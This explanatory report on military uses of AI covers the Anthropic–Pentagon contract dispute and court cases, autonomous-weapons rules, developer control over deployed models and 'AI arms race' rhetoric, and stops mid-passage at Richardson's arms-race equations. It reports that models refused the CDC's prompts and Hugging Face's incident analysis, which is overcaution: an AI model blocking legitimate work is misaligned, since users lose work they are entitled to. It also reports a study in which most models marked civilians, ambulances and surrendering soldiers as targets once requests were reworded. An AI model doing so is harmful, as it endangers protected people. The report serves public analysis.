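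Scale's advertisement showed a user asking which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting damage around it. The chatbot replied with a short list of bombs. Later that month, The Intercept showed the exchange to weapons and targeting specialists, one of whom called the answer "worthless". Before choosing a bomb, military planners establish what the building is for, what effect the commander wants, how thick the walls are and who is nearby, and then calculate which weapon, fuse and angle of attack would achieve that effect.

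Scale replied that the exchange was a hypothetical example for its website and did not represent what the deployed model would produce. The objection is fair, since one marketing image is weak evidence of how well a product works. But Scale chose the example, and it presented the question as one a chatbot could answer, when the question gave too little information and a more useful model would have asked for the missing facts.

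### Anthropic's two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

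In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency could buy location records and other commercial data on millions of people and use a model to compile individual profiles, which human staff would not have time to do.

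On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Hegseth said that the other vendors had never raised such concerns. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), however, describes tensions in late 2025 between the department and AI developers in general over the scope of use.

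Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed him to impose that ban.

### The designations

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that they rest on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Within days, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products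 within 180 days.

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a recent operation, although Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

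### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because different courts hear challenges under the two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mainly for Anthropic on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, so the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that criticism, and it could not. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon granted Anthropic a high-level security clearance, and no official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic the notice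 and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires.

The designation also failed under the 2010 law, which Lin read as applying to covert sabotage by an adversary, not to a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The department's account of the danger had also changed. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this if they wanted to. Her ruling left the department free to use normal procurement to stop buying Claude.

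The case under the 2018 law went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

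On 25 September the same two judges ruled for the government, with the third, Karen Henderson, dissenting. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore stands despite Anthropic's victory in California.

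On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

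### Who should set the limits

The government argues that military use of AI should be under democratic control. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do. If every supplier added its own conditions, commanders would have to work out which lawful orders their software allowed. The practical worry is that an officer facing incoming missiles would not have time to call a supplier for permission. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its two restrictions.

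This is a good reason to choose another supplier. Amodei accepted this and repeatedly offered to help the department move to a different model. It is a much weaker reason to declare the company a security threat. The threat to use the Defense Production Act weakens it further, because using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential.

Anthropic's case begins with freedom of contract. The Pentagon normally buys commercial software on the seller's usual terms if they are lawful and meet its needs, and a seller may decline to offer a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about how Claude fails. If an engine maker says its engine is not certified for flight, an air force would be unwise to insist on using it in an aircraft, even if no law forbids it. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons, at least until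 someone tests Claude for that use and finds it reliable.

The surveillance restriction is harder to defend on technical grounds, because the danger is that Claude might be too good at surveillance. Anthropic objects that the law has gaps, which Congress would normally fill. But until Congress acts, the executive branch largely decides for itself what is lawful, often in secret, and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few outside checks. That check is weak, since a competitor can take the contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater".

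Officials expect companies to restrict other users. In June 2026, Michael said that developers had a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban the weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might meet it by deciding where, for how long and against what class of target to use a weapon. Anthropic's restriction was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's policy, and "all lawful uses"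 could include an autonomous weapon that had passed the department's review.

The directive requires a two-stage review for most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development begins. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At this stage they consider whether the weapon has passed realistic tests, whether operators can understand and stop it, and whether lawyers have found it consistent with the law of war. Some systems are exempt from this review, including ones that defend a base or ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military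 need, although the legal review still applies.

The directive covers weapons, so it would not normally apply to a language model that summarises intelligence or ranks possible targets for an officer. Those uses fall under the department's general AI policy, which Hegseth changed in his January 2026 strategy memorandum. In a subsection on "Responsible AI", headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that contracts include "any lawful use", which means that future suppliers are not supposed to add their own limits.

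Almost everyone who checks compliance works for the department. Its lawyers review weapons, its testing office oversees trials, and its inspector general can investigate. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office's staff by roughly half. Three officials review a weapon before development. One is Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum against it. Congress, the main outside check, has required the department to report changes to the directive and, each year until 2029, the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But reporting a deployment afterward does not stop it, and the secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

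A June 2026 presidential memorandum called for a test range for national security AI and standard methods for validating these systems. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, notes that the range depends on Congress funding it. Ondrejka is a senior executive at a company that sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges the company's interest in such a range. Even so, he argues persuasively for testing decision-support tools, because a faulty planning model gives no sign of failure until a commander relies on it in a crisis.

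### Whether commercial models identify targets

A company can also build limits into the model or into filters around it. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) examined how often such limits work. It tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The researchers gave the models three kinds of task: marking targets in drone images, reporting whether people were visible during a long drone survey, and marking and prioritising targets in satellite images. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated, but the satellite images were real.

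*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets when first asked, and almost all did so once the researchers described the task differently. No automatic filter blocked a request. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or unable to fight. In the satellite images, many marked a school in Minab, Iran, that the United States had bombed in February 2026. This does not establish that AI played any part in choosing the school for the real attack.

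Vals AI's findings are better evidence about missing safeguards than about military usefulness. Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models would pick targets in a working weapon, whether their choices would comply with the law of war, or how they would perform in real American military systems. It also didn't ask them to order strikes, which it says they typically refuse to do.

A safeguard that caught every such request would also block some legitimate ones. A rescue team searching a flooded valley needs a model that finds people in drone images, and the image alone may not show who is asking. A filter could use more context, such as repeated requests for coordinates alongside reports of explosions. Vals AI's results suggest that developers have put far less effort into preventing this kind of misuse than into preventing biological and cyber misuse, for which they already use such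 filters.

### Hosted models, delivered models and downloaded weights

A developer can enforce a usage policy most easily when it runs the model itself. The commercial version of Claude, for example, has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

Claude Gov was a closed model too, but Anthropic had much less control over it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the department's prompts. A monitoring program recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the program could not block anything. The two restrictions were therefore purely contractual. If an analyst had used Claude to sift the records of a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or the department.

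| What the developer can do | Model on the developer's servers | Model delivered to a military network, such as Claude Gov | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See requests | Yes | No | No |
| Block a request automatically | Yes | No | No |
| Train the model to refuse | Yes | Yes, but the customer can test the model and reject it | Yes, but the user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning |
| Cut off a user | At once | By withholding the next version or ending the contract | Only by not publishing future models |

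Keeping the weights secret therefore did not let Anthropic police the Pentagon's use of Claude. But unlike Meta with ChatBIT's developers, Anthropic had a contract with a known customer that wanted later versions. This gave it some bargaining power, but only as long as the department could not easily replace Claude. Government lawyers and contractors might also follow a contract even when nobody outside could catch a breach, which explains why the department fought over the wording of a clause that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

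Training a model to refuse certain requests is the only technical limit that can still work after delivery, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable version. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a similar problem in July 2026 when it used commercial models to investigate a break-in. Ondrejka recounts that the models' safety controls blocked the analysis because it contained attack code. The company finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

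## How "AI arms race" became a common phrase in policy

American officials who want the armed forces to adopt AI faster often say that their country is in an arms race with China. Politicians and executives use the same phrase in arguments about copyright, coal and chip exports. The phrase became common in about 2017 and has remained so through two changes of president.

### Four races in one phrase

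States may compete to field better weapons, train the most capable general models, sell the most AI products, or set the technical standards that other countries adopt. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) treated all four as one competition, stating that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another. If hospitals around the world ran a free Chinese model, China would gain influence over standards, but it might earn nothing and its army would be no stronger. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to avoid "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon. They often prefer "technology race", which they accept could include an arms race in military applications.

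The dispute over selling chips to China shows why the difference matters. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That goal concerns commerce and standards, and it favours exports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted America to win, but he worries about which country will first build the most powerful models. In September 2025 he said that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025).

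### How the phrase spread

Senator Ted Cruz warned in autumn 2016 against "ceding leadership" in AI to China, Russia and others, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026). The next year China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed people in American defence and technology. In August 2017 Wired ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race", and the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg ran similar ones in 2018. That year Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs that "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and by then returned more than 50,000. Google's result counts are rough, but a change of that size probably reflects real growth in the phrase's use.

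Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt as chairman. In its final report in 2021, the commission wrote that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, more research funding and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, later helped develop the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022.

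President Trump's second administration kept using the phrase but changed the policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Six months later, the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers so that the United States and its allies would "win this race".

By January 2026 the phrase was routine in Congress. Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, told colleagues that the country was "in an AI arms race with China" as they considered a bill to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, cited the race to argue for coal power, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited it to attack Trump's chip sales. Blake Moore, a Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy.

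### How often the press used it

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has measured the use of this language twice. Its first study, *Mainframes* (2020), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Foreign Affairs and the news site Defense One for the "competition frame". This meant any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including companies. The study classified each use by whether it was meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself.

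Most uses of the phrase "AI arms race" were explanatory. Among Americans, motivating uses were most often associated with people in the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they were most often associated with the French and Russian governments. Motivating and critical uses were more common in Defense One, which carries opinion pieces, than in Reuters.

The second study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The researchers' software counted the competition frame when a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It also counted three other frames: that AI will create great wealth, take people's jobs, or produce killer robots.

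| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames but appeared in only about one in 77 AI articles. Much of the other AI coverage was ordinary business news.

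The software also missed some uses. The researchers read a sample of 250 articles and found six that arguably should have counted towards one of the frames. At the same rate, the software would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles in which it found no frame, almost as many as the 3,207 it identified. The true shares could therefore be nearly twice as high, though they would still be low.

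The count includes uses of the phrase about rivalry between companies, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in rivalry between states. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30%, and many of those releases were probably about business. The database also lacked the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post.

Both studies found that the arms race frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Opponents of an arms race may have contributed to that peak. In an open letter that year, leading AI scientists, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, warned against starting "a military AI arms race".

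Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years since 2020. Later research has paid more attention to who is speaking. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined a series of Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

### What companies asked for in its name

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and three co-authors have traced how American technology companies cited the race with China in lobbying and congressional hearings over most of a decade. One of the co-authors described the research in Transformer in 2026.

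| Date | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
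| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a full-page newspaper advertisement | A five-point plan to win "the AI War" |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in its comments on the Action Plan | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |

Altman told officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 comments mention China more than 30 times and use it to support every proposal.

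The lobbying has since become better funded. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its offshoot, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors (Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). In May 2026 WIRED found that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms race framing now wins firms government support as well as protecting them from regulation.

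The examples are good evidence of what companies requested, but not of how often the tactic worked, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors chose them to illustrate an argument. Companies also have arguments against regulation that do not require a foreign rival. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a May 2026 study of the industry's influence, found that narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were the most prevalent.

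Officials may also have needed little persuading. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks attribute the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who see dual-use AI as a matter of national security. They describe the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors as one of several objections that critics raise.

### The companies' case

China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the PLA asks suppliers for AI. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that people in China had used its models in apparent influence operations aimed at American debates about AI (Rosen, 2026, *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*). The report may still be accurate even though OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign.

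Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who has written on export controls for open-weight models, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real". But he objects to using it to "unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws or building infrastructure faster, which he thinks need to be judged on their own merits. This seems the right way to treat the companies' requests too. Someone who proposes a looser copyright rule because of China, for example, still has to explain how much it would help and what authors would lose.

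Transformer's article accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". A financial interest does not prove that they are insincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly now manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if people believe him, but he is also betting on his own forecast. Zuckerberg's change of tone is harder to explain by conviction, because he warned senators about Chinese competitors only two years after jogging in Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

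### Racial imagery

McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, argues that the arms race story draws on much older Western fears of Asia. One is the idea of a "clash of civilisations", in which the West and China are cultural opposites and so can hardly cooperate. In 2019, for example, the journalist Craig Smith, who worked with the National Security Commission, traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of its citizens' "docility". In 2023 the US Air Force general Richard Moore defended American military AI by saying "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass".

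The other is the "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asian peoples will overrun or control the West. McInerney compares today's language with American alarm about Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982 two laid-off car workers in Detroit killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, after blaming him for Japanese competition. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so hostility towards China's government cannot fully explain such imagery.

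McInerney gathered the material over 2022 and 2023 by using daily Google alerts and selecting relevant articles, mostly from American media. This method shows that the imagery exists, but not how common it is. McInerney also connects the rhetoric to the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. About 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage, which is a serious sign of profiling. However, the programme covered far more than AI and began when the phrase "AI arms race" was still fairly new.

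### How Chinese officials describe the rivalry

Chinese officials mostly write about AI as a means of economic development. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, compared AI to the "steam engine, electricity and the internet" in the state newspaper People's Daily. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use across the economy more than a goal to reach first.

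Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that the stronger forms of the race narrative are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). That may be slightly overstated, since *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms race as an argument against regulation in both the United States and China, although its evidence is mainly American. Public documents also reveal little about private aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says only that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

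When Chinese officials do describe a conflict, they often accuse the United States of "hegemonism", an old term in Chinese diplomacy for a great power's attempts to dominate other countries. China's foreign ministry applied the charge to technology in a February 2023 paper on American hegemony, complaining about sanctions on Huawei and restrictions on advanced technologies including AI. The charge casts the United States as holding other countries back and China as defending its right to develop. It is as convenient for Beijing as the idea of a race is for American companies, because it makes any export control look like bullying, whatever the security reason for it.

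The American phrase also affects debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the idea of a race also makes guardrails harder to argue for in Washington, where opponents of regulation ask why America should slow down if China will not.

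### The postponed executive order

On 21 May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI a few hours before he was due to sign it. Under the order, companies could have voluntarily given security agencies their most advanced models to test for up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

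People involved gave other reasons for the postponement. One source said Trump "just hates regulation" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, though Musk publicly denied pressing him to drop the order. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licence in practice and that a later government could make it compulsory. Agencies had argued over who should run the tests, and an industry source questioned why the Treasury had a leading role in fixing security flaws. Several chief executives also could not attend the ceremony (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

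The timing suggests that lobbying and Trump's dislike of regulation mattered more than competition with China. China was just as much a competitor during the weeks when officials negotiated the text, whereas the lobbying calls came in the last hours. On 2 June, twelve days later, Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models (Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Concern about China's progress might explain why he wanted a shorter wait, but so would the companies' wish to release products sooner. Pressure from his own supporters may explain why he signed anything. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had written to him in May in favour of compulsory testing and approval.

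### Company leaders who want to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Amodei had previously warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, but he now also wanted governments to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

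Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that protect established firms from newer rivals, and added that the companies faced huge legal liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Both motives are plausible, but a joint slowdown would also delay products these companies want to sell. The call for a slowdown is therefore better evidence of sincere concern than Altman's 2017 warning about China, which came with a request for billions of dollars.

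## Whether the competition is an arms race

Trump's reply to the call for a slowdown, "Whoever wins AI, wins", is sound advice only if the United States and China are in a race and going faster benefits the country that does it. Political scientists' definitions of an arms race can be used to test the first claim. Game theory helps with the second, though mostly by showing which facts it depends on.

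### Wallace's definition

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Two or more states raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of each other, not for domestic reasons. Wallace also required the states to have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. He put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, which may reach 20 or 25%.

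The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War was a classic arms race. In 1909 Britain decided to build eight large warships under a single year's programme because it feared that Germany was catching up. A state that merely modernises its forces does not meet the definition, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for an unusually fast build-up.

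Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on capabilities and interdependence. He objects on the basis of spending, citing an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that makes the best use of the technology.

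Wallace's test concerns growth in spending, however, and Scharre's figure is AI's share of the budget. His figure does mean that AI could not have caused abnormal growth in the whole budget, because doubling the Pentagon's AI research in a year would have raised total spending by only 0.7%. But judging by total spending would also miss a race in any other small class of weapon.

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, objected in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre agrees, and compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed warfare without being weapons. The comparison is a good reason not to call the whole contest an arms race. It is a weaker objection to using the term for a narrower contest over drones or targeting software, since states have raced to build particular machines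 that use engines.

### The American figures for 2027

Scharre's figures are now out of date. The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts the rise at about 44% and calls it the largest since the Korean War. Both figures are far above Wallace's threshold.

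The request for drones rose even faster. DefenseScoop (2026) reports a request of $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and related logistics, four times the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems a year earlier. Bloomberg Government reports that the request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group rose about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. That comparison is less fair, because most of the jump reflects the small size of the group's earlier budget.

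Not all of this money is for AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Billion dollars | Share of the $1.5 trillion request |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 1.1% |
| Defending against unmanned systems | 14.4 | 1.0% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 0.9% |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | 4.5 | 0.3% |
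| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 0.3% |

"Collaborative autonomy", presumably software that lets machines work together, is the item closest to AI and makes up a twelfth of the drone request. The other items probably include some AI too, but a drone that a pilot steers by radio may contain none.

The drone money was also only a request, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of it depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills. In October, Hegseth was still asking Congress for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. Oliverio treats this request as separate from the $53.6 billion, though the two may overlap. Hegseth called the $50 billion a one-time investment, whereas the historical arms races went on for years.

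The increase has other reasons besides China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, and says that American operations in 2026 exposed shallow stocks of munitions. The committee notes that its recommended budget, though a record after adjusting for inflation, is only 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average. That percentage is relevant to whether the country can afford the budget, but Wallace's test is about growth in military spending.

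### China's side

An arms race needs at least two participants, and the evidence for a Chinese surge is weaker. China's official defence budget grew by about 7% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race. Outside analysts generally believe the true total is higher. China does not publish a figure for military AI spending, and the PLA procurement requests that CSET studied were mostly small and experimental.

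The contest over military AI is not yet an arms race by Wallace's definition. The United States has proposed a very large spending increase, only partly for AI and only partly because of China, and there is no public evidence of a matching Chinese increase. This could change quickly if Congress approves the money and China responds.

### The best case for calling it a race

Spending may be the wrong way to measure an AI arms race, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Battleships were so expensive that no country could build a fleet without distorting its national budget. By contrast, a million of the $50 to $100 guidance modules that Ukraine puts on its drones would cost at most $100 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of the Pentagon's 2027 request. Two countries could equip their entire drone forces with machine vision without approaching Wallace's threshold.

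The planned numbers of weapons are unusual. Hegseth expects the Pentagon to have "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems" in 2026 and millions in later years. He also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

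Scharre himself describes something like a race, an "arms race in speed". Biologists use "arms race" for predators and prey that both evolve to be faster without gaining on each other. If one army's software reacts in a second and its rival's officers take a minute, the rival is under pressure to automate too, even if it would prefer to keep people in charge. Both could end up with forces that act faster than their leaders can follow. Stock exchanges have had this problem with high-speed trading programs, which contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no equivalent authority exists to halt a battle.

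Ukraine and Russia are closer to an arms race than the United States and China are. Russian jamming encouraged Ukrainian companies to add machine vision and fibre-optic cable to their drones, and each side keeps adapting to the other. But the two are already at war, and most research on arms races concerns states at peace.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, described how two states might drive each other's armament. Let x be the first state's level of arms and y the second's. They change over time as follows:

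dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

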